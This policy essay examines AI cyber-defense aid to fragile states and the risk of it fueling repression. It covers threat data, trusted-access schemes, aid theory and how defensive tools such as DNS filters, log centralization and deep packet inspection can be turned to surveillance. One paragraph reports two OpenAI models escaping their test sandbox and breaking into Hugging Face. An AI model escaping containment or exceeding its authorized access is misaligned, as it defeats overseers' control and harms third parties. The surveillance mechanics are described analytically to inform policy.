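# Providing AI-enabled cyber defense to fragile states without entrenching repression

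## What is being offered to fragile states and what could go wrong

AI-enabled cyber defense is the use of AI models to find and fix flaws in software, detect intrusions and respond to attacks. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A handful of American and Chinese companies own the strongest models for this work, so most governments can get them only from abroad.

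The governments of fragile states are among the least able to protect themselves. These governments have weak capacity, weak legitimacy or both, and they face conflict or crisis. Somalia is a clear example. Attackers broke into its electronic visa system in 2025, and the United States and Britain publicly warned about the breach. Security assistance is outside help for the security forces of such a state, in the form of weapons, equipment, money, training or advice. Britain, for example, currently funds a police program against cybercrime in Africa.

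Some of what a donor or vendor might send is dual-use technology, which has both a protective or civilian use and a military or repressive one. A device that inspects network traffic for malicious software can, with different settings, identify people who visit an opposition website. A government that cannot keep extortionists out of its customs service's networks may also jail journalists, and the same equipment can help it stop the extortionists and find the journalists.

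### How large the threat is

The most quoted figures on the threat to poorer countries come from INTERPOL, the international police organization, and are much weaker evidence than they look. According to its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), AI played a part in 55 percent of African cybercrime cases in 2025, and reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Commentaries such as allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) have repeated both figures.

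INTERPOL's 55 percent figure most likely means that about 20 African governments reported seeing AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. It comes from a survey sent to 49 African member countries, 36 of which replied. The report divides the figure into 47 percent "occasionally" and 8 percent "frequently", which makes little sense for individual crimes but is a natural way for a police agency to describe its caseload. Those percentages also match 17 and 3 countries out of 36. The August press release made a much stronger claim, describing AI as "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" (INTERPOL, 2026). The response rate was lowest in East Africa (56 percent) and Central Africa (63 percent), where several of the continent's most fragile states lie.

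INTERPOL took the loss figures from Microsoft. Microsoft's press release *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) called them the "total value of cybercrime" and credited the World Economic Forum. But in the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025), they are the losses tied to two police operations, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) also describes the first figure as the worldwide loss from the cases that the police had worked on. About $300 million of the second figure came from a single investment fraud in Zambia, the news site CyberScoop reported. Without that case, the 2025 total would be roughly $185 million, slightly below the 2024 total. The apparent doubling therefore reflects which gangs the police caught and does not show a trend for the continent.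 INTERPOL also gives an estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage for 2025, ten times the Serengeti 2.0 figure, but concedes that national loss data are inconsistent.

Individual attacks are better evidence of need. In August 2025, ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, stopped cargo clearance at Nigeria's main ports and caused an estimated $18 million in storage fees. The same month, a suspected ransomware attack hit the systems that monitor Uganda's national power grid. In Namibia, attackers took about 500,000 records from the national telecoms provider, a breach INTERPOL traces to an administrative portal left open to the internet.

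The Namibian case suggests that much of the problem predates AI. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for weak points, found more than 6,000 vulnerabilities across Africa in 2025, which INTERPOL describes as publicly known and easy to exploit. At a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025), the former US cyber diplomat Christopher Painter worried that talk of AI would crowd out basics that many developing countries still lack, such as trained police and a national CERT (computer emergency response team, which coordinates responses to cyber incidents). Luis Adrián Salazar, a former technology minister of Costa Rica, added that such governments think about poverty and access to water before AI.

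### Who supplies what in late 2026

American laboratories control the most capable models and decide who may use them for security work, a practice known as trusted access. Anthropic began *Project Glasswing* (2026) on April 7, giving Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It did not release the model to the public. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries.

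Anthropic has not named the countries in its announcements and told reporters that it would not, according to the trade publication IDM. The Financial Times published a list, reprinted by Business Today (2026), of thirteen rich countries and India. The list has fourteen names, so it is probably incomplete. Based on these press reports, India is the only developing country publicly known to have members in Glasswing. The list includes no fragile or African states.

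The rules have changed since June. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded scheme, described on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, and moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier. Every tier now includes Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
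| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Government teams are eligible, so a national CERT in a country where Anthropic does business could ask for the lowest tier, which it could not do in April. It would need a paid plan, proof of identity, multi-factor login and access keys that it replaces every week, with stricter login rules from December 15. It would normally also have to let Anthropic retain its data so that the company can watch for misuse. Alternatively, an approved security firm can use the model on a customer's behalf and hand over only the finished work. A ministry could get protection this way without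 using the model or learning to run it. The membership is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any agency in Africa or in a fragile state elsewhere has used either route since October.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the company's approach as "democratizing" cyber defense among trusted actors. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI has granted access to the European Commission. According to Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), OpenAI's action plan proposes to extend trusted access to allied democracies over time. None of these accounts lists a developing-country government among the recipients.

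Fragile states do benefit indirectly. Many Glasswing members maintain software used worldwide, so when they fix a flaw in Linux, a ministry in Mogadishu can get the fix too by installing the update. The thousands of known, unpatched flaws that Shadowserver counted suggest that such updates often aren't installed. Anthropic has tried helping more directly in the US. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a fund of up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments that cannot pay for their own security.

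Most Western government aid is of an older kind. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office pays for INTERPOL's African Joint Operation against Cybercrime, which gives police forces intelligence, operational planning and technical support. Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies instead build mobile networks, data centers and safe city systems (packages of cameras, analytics and command centers for police and city governments), often with loans from Chinese state banks. Chinese laboratories also lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without asking the developer each time. These models might therefore help states escape dependence on a single supplier. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months.

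### The argument over wider access

Anthropic argues for restricting access to Mythos Preview because attackers could use it to find the same flaws that defenders do. The model has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When Anthropic widened Glasswing in June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It also expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, or as early as December 2026, and restricting access gives defenders time to patch before then.

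The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes a sliding scale of access in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and by default deny the most dangerous ones to everyone except selected defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon, who have both worked there, acknowledge that restricting access delays benefits, makes developers' claims hard to check, and sharply divides those who have the model from those who do not. They also think a head start is worthless if defenders waste it. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities need engineers, money and tools adapted to their own systems, which access to a model does not provide.

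On the other side, Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues against restricting access, citing an incident from July 2026. During an internal test of their hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where much of the industry stores models and data. Hugging Face tried to use the best commercial models to read more than 17,000 log entries, but their safety filters blocked the request because the logs were full of working attack code. The company finished the job with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face had not been on Anthropic's list, and Yadav argues that no list can anticipate the next victim. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available. Yadav also thinks that restriction fails to achieve its own aim, since Chinese developers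 keep publishing strong models anyway.

Chatham House, the London think tank, adds the political objection that if most governments and central banks are shut out, they may come to depend on US companies for their security. Anthropic does not really dispute that access should eventually be broad, since it expects hundreds of thousands of organizations to need the most advanced cyber tools. The disagreement is over who should get access first and how quickly it should expand.

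Much of the disagreement over how quickly to widen access depends on two questions of fact. The first is how soon attackers will get equal tools without anyone's permission. The eight-month lag and Anthropic's own forecast both support widening access faster. The second, which probably matters more for fragile states, is whether the excluded defenders could use the model if they had it. The evidence on this is discouraging. Anthropic itself says that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying and patching them, and a country that leaves an administrative portal open to the internet needs a few competent administrators more urgently than it needs Mythos.

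Both camps worry far more about criminals and hostile states getting hold of the tool than about abuse by a lawful recipient, such as an interior ministry. Anthropic's list of acts forbidden in every tier includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, but not spying on dissidents. The company's general usage policy also applies.

### What could go wrong, including by doing nothing

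Repression is state action that punishes or prevents dissent, from torture and political imprisonment to bans on assembly. Its digital forms include internet filtering and shutdowns, monitoring, and arrests for online speech. Blaming foreign aid for any of this requires showing that the government repressed more, or more effectively, than it would have without the aid. That is hard to show because governments that receive security assistance are often already repressive.

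A recipient is dependent on a supplier when it cannot afford to run, repair or replace a system without it. This risk was demonstrated in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. The company objected that the order rested on a narrow and minor bypass of its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security firms' frustration. Access returned about two weeks later, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026)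 reported. Large American customers could wait or turn to another model, but a small CERT that had built its monitoring around one model might have had nothing to fall back on.

In aid, alignment means a recipient's movement toward its supplier's positions in diplomacy, technical standards or procurement. This sense is unrelated to Lutnick's remark or to the behavior of AI systems. Some advisers openly recommend aligning with a supplier. At the 2025 panel, the attorney Philipp Grabensee told developing countries to make deals quickly with the United States or China, trading something for access to their models. Chatham House lists public data, energy and preferential treatment as things a government might offer. It doubts the bargain is a good one, since a friendly government still has no guarantee of getting the best models in a crisis.

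Withholding help does harm too. Cyberattacks shut down ports, leave power companies unable to monitor their grids, and put stolen identity records in the hands of fraudsters. A poorly defended government may also respond to an attack by restricting its citizens. Before Tanzania's 2025 election, attackers took over government-linked social media accounts, and the authorities responded by blocking X nationwide. Better account security might have prevented the break-in and so removed the pretext for the block. A government that one supplier turns away can also go to another, which may ask fewer questions.

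Nobody can yet measure how AI cyber aid affects any of this. Glasswing began in April 2026 and the present tiers in October, its members are mostly secret, and no fragile state is known to be among them. Even if one joined now, changes in its political imprisonment or United Nations votes would take years to show up in the data. So we have to rely on evidence about older aid: military and police assistance, telecoms and surveillance exports, and earlier cyber programs.

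Using the record of older aid to judge AI-enabled defense could mislead in either direction. That record looks too pessimistic in one respect, because a rifle or a filtering box stays with the recipient, while a hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can keep records of its use and cut off a customer who abuses it. But the record may also understate the risk of surveillance, which used to need many people to read what it collected. A model that can work through 17,000 log entries for a defender can do the same with intercepted messages.

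## What theory says about when outside help raises repression

Research on military aid offers the most developed account of why outside help might make a government more repressive. *Arming the Peace* (Sullivan, Blanken and Rice, 2020) studies countries that had recently come out of civil war. It argues that a leader who wants to stay in power can spend limited money on public goods such as schools and courts, which win broad support and help the economy grow but also make it easier for opponents to organize. Or the leader can reward a small circle of supporters and use force against everyone else. Most governments do some of both, and Sullivan and colleagues think security assistance pushes them toward force in two ways.

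One way outside help can raise repression is by making it cheaper for the leader. Police, informers and equipment use up money that a leader could otherwise hand to supporters, so repression costs the leader less when a foreign government pays for them. The leader also depends less on taxes, and so has less reason to keep taxpayers productive and content.

The other is the balance of power inside the state. A leader can hand out foreign weapons, training and money as favors to officers. The security forces then grow stronger relative to courts, parliament and civilian ministries, and have more to lose from reform. Sullivan's 2021 essay for the Modern War Institute gives Uganda as an example. About $2 billion a year in Western economic and military aid has helped President Yoweri Museveni buy the loyalty of his generals, whose forces intimidate his opponents. Similarly, Tilly's *War Making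 and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) argues that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the means to fight wars, and that these bargains produced courts and assemblies that constrained the rulers. States that get their armies from abroad can skip this bargaining.

Cyber aid could increase repression either by making surveillance cheaper, as a model that reads intercepted messages does, or by strengthening security agencies. A patching service doesn't help find dissidents, but if the interior ministry runs it, the ministry gains staff, budget and access to other agencies' networks.

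Sullivan and colleagues say aid is neither necessary nor sufficient for repression, although their regressions link the two. After El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992, American military aid continued at about $4 million a year, yet the security forces became much less violent toward opponents. The United States had pushed the government to disband the units that supplied the death squads.

### What cheaper monitoring does to both sides

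The cost argument is incomplete because opponents can use new technology too. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020) presents a mathematical model that accounts for this. A government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other steps to stop opponents from organizing. An opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into mobilizing. The government stops the group at an early stage with probability S(*r*). If that fails, the group brings the government down with probability G(*p*), so the chance that the government falls is [1 − S(*r*)]G(*p*). Better technology, *t*, makes effort easier for one side or both.

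In the simplest example, S(*r*) = *r*, G(*p*) = *p*, and technology helps only the government. When each side responds optimally to the other, *r* = *t*/(1 + *t*) and *p* = 1/(1 + *t*). Doubling *t* from 1 to 2 raises the government's chance of stopping its opponents early from 50 to 67 percent. It also cuts the government's chance of falling from 25 to 11 percent, partly because the opposition expects more repression and tries less. These percentages depend on formulas chosen for convenience and are not predictions about any real country, but the direction of the changes is the same for a broad class of cost and probability functions.

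Preventive repression also rises when technology helps both sides, and even when it helps only the opposition, because the government expects stronger opponents and acts earlier. A donor that secures activists' phones might therefore provoke more surveillance. The activists would still mobilize more than before and the government would be worse off, so Dragu and Lupu expect authoritarian governments to block such technology if they can.

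In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that dictators often don't know who opposes them, so they buy off the public with broad benefits. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, a dictator can repress them and spend less on everyone else.

### The argument that stronger states abuse people less

A long-standing objection is that many abuses happen because states are too weak. Englehart (2009), in *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights*, argues that weak governments can neither control their own police and soldiers nor protect people from private violence. Englehart compared countries over time and found that personal security was less well protected where tax revenue was low, corruption was high, and law and order was poor. In a book on the same theme, Englehart adds that even strong authoritarian states tend to have better human rights conditions than weak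 ones. If so, withholding help from a fragile state could leave its citizens less safe.

Parts of cyber defense fit this argument well. Keeping extortionists out of the customs service's computers protects tax revenue, one of Englehart's measures of capacity. Sullivan and colleagues should also worry about this kind of aid less than most, because a government that can collect taxes has more reason to care about taxpayers.

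Englehart's result is less reassuring about surveillance, because extrajudicial killings depended heavily on state capacity but political imprisonment depended more on how democratic the country was. Police who shoot people without orders are a sign of weak control, whereas jailing a journalist after reading her messages usually takes a decision and some competence. A tool that makes a government more competent could plausibly reduce the shootings and increase the arrests.

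### Why suppliers have trouble controlling how their aid is used

A supplier that wants its help used only for defense has a principal-agent problem, because it (the principal) relies on a recipient (the agent) whose aims differ from its own and whose conduct it can't fully see. Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, argues that this problem is severe in American military aid, because many recipients fear their own generals more than the foreign enemies or terrorists that worry Washington, and so promote loyal officers over competent ones. The United States invested more than $25 billion in Iraq's security forces between 2003 and 2011, while Iraqi leaders filled the officer corps with sectarian loyalists. In 2014 the army collapsed in Mosul when a much smaller Islamic State force attacked.

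Suppliers choose aid because it is cheaper than sending troops, but it leaves them with few of their own people in the country to monitor how it is used. Money is also hard to track. If a donor pays for network defense, the government can spend its own network budget on something else, including surveillance. Biddle, Macdonald and Baker conclude in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (2017) that small programs usually achieve little, and that even the best case is modest and requires intrusive supervision and conditions.

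Studies of how well armies fight bear only indirectly on repression. *Arming Agents or Assailants?*, a University of Maryland dissertation, applies the theory behind those studies to repression itself. It predicts more abuse when oversight is weak, the donor and recipient governments want different things, punishment is unlikely, or the recipient has much to gain. It also argues that equipment gets less oversight than education.

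Rulers may resist a competent CERT less than a competent army, because a CERT can hardly stage a coup and both ruler and supplier want the ports open. Biddle notes that governments in the Philippines and South Vietnam tolerated professional training for small special forces units more readily than for the regular army. The bigger conflict of interest in cyber aid is probably over who counts as a threat. The supplier is concerned with criminals and foreign hackers, but the ruler may also count the opposition.

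Close supervision helps citizens only if the supplier is looking for abuse. Biddle's best example is the Korean War, when American officers took command of South Korea's army, controlled unit budgets and threatened to withdraw support from units that performed badly. The army improved enormously. But Sullivan and colleagues also cite South Korea as a case where aid fed repression, including torture, mass killings and illegal surveillance. American advisers ignored these abuses because they wanted an effective anticommunist force. Similarly, a cyber supplier could run a strict program but miss a police unit searching for dissidents because it checks its logs only for criminal hacking.

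### Conditions and the trouble with enforcing them

The political scientist Walter Ladwig compares two ways for a donor to get what it wants: inducement, which means giving aid and public support freely in the hope of cooperation, and conditionality, which means tying aid to specific actions. His main case is El Salvador, where Washington switched between the two, as he explained in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016). The Carter administration used conditions with some success. The Reagan administration tried inducement, got little for it, and in late 1983 sent Vice President George H. W. Bush with a secret ultimatum. Political reform followed, but when Washington relaxed its demands, reform stopped and political violence grew. New conditions around 1990 helped push the government to negotiate with the rebels.

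Ladwig's book also covers the Philippines and Vietnam. According to NDU Press (2018), it found that client governments almost always complied with conditions and never changed policy for inducements alone. But Washington used only conditions in the Philippines and almost only inducements in early Vietnam, so other differences between the countries could explain the results. El Salvador allows a better comparison, though Ucko notes in *Article Review 69* (2017) that only three of its sixteen episodes involved inducement.

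Ucko still accepts the conclusion but doubts that it is easy to apply. Salvadoran presidents could not always control their own army, so a president's promise did not guarantee that soldiers would comply. Congress and the White House sent different signals. Donors can also demand the wrong thing. In 1984, American conditions forced through austerity measures that brought thousands of protesters into the streets.

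Donors rarely use conditions, which is odd if they work. Biddle argues that this is because threats and promises undermine each other. A donor that publicly calls a government vital to its security will have trouble convincing that government that it might leave. But if the donor keeps threatening to leave, the government has little reason to take risks on the donor's behalf. Monitoring is also poor, so donors often lack clear evidence of misuse.

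Metz rejects most of this in *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2023), which draws on more than one hundred interviews with American advisers and retired Iraqi generals. She argues that advisers usually knew about the corruption and favoritism and could have made small, believable cuts to aid without abandoning anyone. They kept to teaching and persuasion because the US Army finds those methods easier on its own bureaucracy. Her argument is convincing for the armies she studied, since an adviser attached to a battalion can see that it never trains. Detecting that someone has used a network sensor to look up a journalist is much harder, unless the system keeps records that the supplier can read.

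Rival suppliers weaken threats further. Biddle notes that Iraq could respond to American conditions by turning to Iran, and to Iranian conditions by turning to the United States. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that fear of losing partners to China, Russia or Iran now keeps Washington from imposing any conditions.

### A worked example

A small model helps show how these arguments fit together. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that a leader represses if

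B > C + P + qV

A leader who represses gains a benefit B, bears the cost C of monitoring opponents, and faces a domestic penalty P, such as court rulings or lost votes. The supplier has probability q of detecting the abuse and withdrawing aid worth V to the leader. B is fixed at 10.

| Situation | C | P | C + P | Does the leader repress? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 8 | 4 | 12 | No |
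| Monitoring tool | 3 | 4 | 7 | Yes, unless qV is at least 3 |
| Monitoring tool and stronger courts | 3 | 8 | 11 | No |
| Patching tool | 8 | 4 | 12 | No |

The monitoring tool changes the leader's choice unless the threat of withdrawal is strong enough. If the aid is worth 20 to the leader, a q of 0.15, about one chance in seven, is enough. If a rival supplier offers a substitute, so that the leader would lose only 5 without the aid, q has to be 0.6, which few donors could promise. Courts that raise P to 8 stop the repression whatever the supplier does.

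The threat of withdrawal works best when V is high, which usually means the recipient depends on the donor's system. A donor has good reasons to make its system easy to replace, but doing so takes away some of its power to punish abuse, a trade-off that strengthening courts doesn't involve.

q is really two chances multiplied together: that the supplier notices, and that it then acts. If it notices half of all abuses and acts on a fifth of those, q is 0.1, too low even when V is 20. Biddle thinks both chances are low in military aid, while Metz thinks suppliers notice well enough and choose not to act. If Metz is right, better logging of how an AI tool is used would achieve little by itself.

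Suppliers can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to the recipient, as when the United States ordered foreign users of Anthropic's models cut off in June 2026. Arbitrary cutoffs like this make a good record less valuable. If a leader who behaves well still expects a 10 percent chance of losing the aid, q has to rise from 0.15 to 0.25 to have the same effect.

The patching tool looks safe in the table because C stays at 8, but it might not be safe if it strengthened the interior ministry so much that P fell from 4 to 1. C + P would then be 9, and the leader would repress unless qV was at least 1. The same could happen if the government put the money it saved on patching into surveillance.

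AI may be lowering C even without aid. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of mass surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that widely available language models can already classify text, analyze social networks and write code, all of which state surveillance systems use. Suppose such tools cut C to 5 before any donor arrives. The leader would already repress, since C + P is 9. A donated monitoring tool might make the repression worse, but it couldn't change whether the leader represses. A patching program with believable conditions could then reduce repression, because a qV of 1 would be enough for the government to give up surveillance to keep its ports running. I would put more weight on this possibility if Ladwig's evidence didn't come from only a few countries, all of them at war.

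### What the example leaves out

The model treats the government as one person. In practice a telecoms ministry may want secure networks while the intelligence service wants access to them, and a tool given to one may end up with the other. An agency may also abuse a tool without the leader's knowledge, as Englehart's account of weak states would suggest, and threatening the leader then does little good.

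It also leaves out mistakes. The leader acts on a guess about q, which may be wrong. A supplier may miss real abuse or punish an innocent agency. A monitoring tool may flag the wrong people, which adds to the harm without adding to B.

Foreign attackers are missing too. They can raise B by giving a government a pretext, as they did before Tanzania blocked X. Good defense would then lower B. Attackers might also steal the data a monitoring system has collected.

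Finally, citizens in the model don't react. In Dragu and Lupu's model, opponents mostly respond to cheaper surveillance by lying low, but Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* shows that surveillance can also stimulate dissent when citizens have public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate. A leader who expected that would include it in P.

### Predictions that data could test

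The theories disagree enough for evidence to help choose between them:

- If cost is the main mechanism, repression should rise after a government receives monitoring tools and stay about the same after it receives only patching help. If the balance of power matters more, the choice of agency should matter even for patching help, with worse results when it goes to an interior ministry than to a civilian CERT.
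- Surveillance, censorship and political arrests should rise before killings do. Killings might even fall, either because fewer protests form, as Dragu and Lupu suggest, or because the state controls its police better, as Englehart would say. A fall in killings therefore can't show which theory is right, and a study that counts only violent abuse could miss the harm altogether.
- Similar aid should do less damage where courts and legislatures can punish the leader.
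- Conditions should work better when the supplier can see how the recipient uses a tool, and worse after a rival supplier arrives.
- If Xu is right, governments that gain better surveillance should also cut broad public benefits.

Any test also has to account for how donors choose recipients. Biddle reports that American military aid has gone disproportionately to governments that vote against the United States at the UN, with a weaker tendency to go to corrupt governments.

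## Which defensive tools can also watch citizens

To test whether monitoring tools bring more repression than help with patching does, we first need to know which tools monitor. We can ask what data a tool collects, who holds that data, and what someone would have to change to use the tool against a journalist or an opposition party. Product names are less useful, because a "threat detection platform" may cover 200 laptops or a whole country's internet traffic.

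### Tools that stay on the ministry's own machines

Installing patches exposes the least information about citizens, since it requires only a list of machines and the software on each. The ministry or its contractor keeps that list. Whoever controls the update channel could use it to install spyware, but only on machines that accept updates from it.

Flaw-finding models, by contrast, search program code, which normally contains no personal data, and produce a list of weaknesses. The developer, the AI company and sometimes a CERT hold that list. A government can use the list for offense by keeping a flaw secret and exploiting it. For example, an unpatched flaw in a phone's operating system can give an intelligence service access to a dissident's messages, microphone and location. Anthropic's public list (2026) includes a flaw in Rocket.Chat, which organizations run on their own servers for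 internal messaging. The flaw gave outsiders administrator powers without a valid login, so a newsroom that hadn't updated its server would have been exposed to anyone who knew about it.

Attackers seem to have used few of these discoveries so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. But that count includes only reported flaws, and an intelligence service would not report the ones it meant to use.

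Backups contain everything the ministry stores, including old mail, and are kept in its own building or with a cloud company. An official looking for a leaker could search them without touching the employee's computer. Account security tools, such as a second login step, record who logged in, when and from where. They reveal little about people outside the ministry unless the government requires the same login for public services.

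Endpoint detection is a program on each laptop or server that looks for signs of a break-in. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a guide from a group of national cyber agencies, lists what to collect from it, including recent commands, downloads, network connections and the web addresses a person has typed. The supplier often stores these records in its cloud, and the ministry's security staff can search them. The staff could find employees who read a banned newspaper just by running a new search. Monitoring an independent journalist this way is harder, because someone has to install the program on the journalist's computer. Reporters at a state broadcaster have less protection, since the state already owns their machines.

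### Domain-name filtering

The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use to reach it. A protective filter checks each name against a list of malicious sites, and if it finds a match, it returns no address or sends the user to a warning page. *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, notes that to set up a simple version, an organization only needs to point its computers at the provider's server. This makes the filter attractive to a ministry with few engineers.

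The provider can see every domain name that users look up, and either the provider or the customer should keep these records for later investigations. The records don't show which page someone read, but the domain name of a clinic or an opposition party may reveal enough about that person. All nine commercial services that NSA and CISA compared could also block categories of content and apply different rules to different groups or devices, and blocking a news site only requires adding it to the blocklist.

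Blocking outside DNS services helps protect an organization's network, but doing so across a country can also limit which websites the public can reach. NSA and CISA advise organizations to block these services because malware can use them to get around the filter. In 2024, Malaysian internet providers imposed a similar restriction on the public. They intercepted queries that customers had sent to Google and Cloudflare and returned their own answers, which stopped people from using those services to reach blocked sites, according to Developing Telecoms' *MCMC instructs Malaysian ISPs to redirect alternate DNS requests*. The regulator said it was protecting Malaysians from scams, gambling and pornography. But users also lost access to legitimate sites such as ArtStation, and some VPN apps and game consoles had trouble, SoyaCincau (2024) reported. Three weeks before the providers' deadline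 to comply fully, the communications minister told the regulator not to go ahead, according to Internet Society's *Malaysia Shelves Web Traffic Re-routing Plan After Censorship Concerns* (2024).

Careless blocking rules also do more damage when applied nationwide. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023) reconstructed about 16,500 of the Turkmen government's blocking rules and found that more than 6,000 would also block unrelated sites. One rule blocked every address ending in .cyou, more than 770,000 in total.

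### How central log collection works

A log is a record of events on a machine. Attackers who move between machines leave a trace on each, so defenders collect the logs in one place:

1. Each machine records an event. Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* recommends including the time, the device, the internet addresses at both ends and, where appropriate, the user and the command.
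2. The machine sends a copy to a central store.
3. Software there converts the records to one format and one clock, so that an analyst can follow the same person across different systems.
4. The store keeps them for months, because an organization can take up to 18 months to discover a break-in.
5. A monitoring program takes the most useful records and looks for suspicious combinations, such as a login from a new country followed by a large download.
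6. An analyst, or increasingly a model, investigates the alert.

The third step makes the system useful both to a defender and to someone looking for a leaker. Mail logs typically hold senders, recipients, subject lines and attachment names. An official could use them to list everyone who wrote to a newspaper in the week before a damaging story, without opening any messages. To extend this to citizens, a government would connect the records of phone companies and internet providers.

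It matters a lot who keeps the records. If each ministry keeps its own, the interior minister has to ask the others for theirs, but if a national center under the interior ministry keeps them all, the minister already has them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It identified the centralization of administrative data, and its later use for policing and political punishment, as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices.

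Security advice gives some reason to collect less data. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* discourages "logging for the sake of logging" and strongly discourages using the monitoring program to store everything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre ranks sixteen log sources for office networks, starting with critical systems, internet-facing services and login servers. Web, DNS and email logs, which reveal most about what people read and whom they write to, rank twelfth to fourteenth. A small ministry could start with the first few sources and get much of the benefit, though it would still miss some phishing. For mobile phones, however, the same guide ranks web and DNS logs first.

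### How deep packet inspection works

Internet traffic travels in small packets, each with an address on the outside and content inside. An ordinary router needs only the address. Deep packet inspection examines the content and pattern of the traffic as well:

1. The operator either routes traffic through the inspection device, which can then block it, or sends the device a copy to analyze.
2. The device groups packets into connections by matching the addresses and port numbers at both ends, and puts them in order.
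3. It identifies the application behind each connection. Encryption hides the content, but browsers usually reveal the name of the site when they connect. The size and timing of packets can also give away a VPN or a messaging app.
4. It compares the connection with a list of rules, for example one that matches a server known to control ransomware.
5. It lets the connection through, slows it, blocks it or records it.
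6. To put a name to a record, the operator matches the internet address and time with an internet provider's customer records.

A defender rarely needs step 6, except to warn someone whose computer is infected. The operator can use the same equipment to find the readers of an opposition website by adding the site's name to the rules in step 4, choosing "record" in step 5 and then carrying out step 6.

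A monitoring device on a ministry's own connection captures the traffic of staff and of outsiders who use the ministry's services, and the ministry holds the records. The same device at a national gateway captures nearly everyone's international traffic, and the records usually go to a telecoms regulator, a state operator or a security service. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, has sold governments national systems of this kind.

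Decryption removes the protection that encryption gives in step 3. An inspection server impersonates the user and the website to each other and reads everything that passes between them, including passwords and messages. This works only if the user's device trusts a digital certificate from the server's operator. An employer can install the certificate on its own laptops, but a government needs citizens to install it themselves. Kazakhstan asked its citizens to do so in 2019, and Google, Mozilla and Apple responded by making their browsers reject the country's certificate. Many messaging apps also add a layer of encryption that an inspection server can't remove.

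Forensic tools copy a phone or disk and recover files, messages and sometimes deleted material, so that investigators can trace a break-in. The laboratory, often a police one, keeps the copy. An officer can abuse these tools without modifying them by connecting a different person's phone, as Serbian police did with Cellebrite's products. The only barriers to such abuse are legal, such as warrants.

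### What AI adds to monitoring

AI has clear defensive uses. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped a Glasswing member bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes systems that continuously monitor networks and user behavior, but says the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled settings.

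The same capacity could save a government much of the labor of spying on its staff. For a rough estimate, suppose that 200 employees each handle 40 messages a day. Reading all 8,000 would take about 17 full-time readers at a minute per message. If messages average 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), a model would process about 8 million tokens a day, which would cost $8 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Models can also sort photographs and voice recordings.

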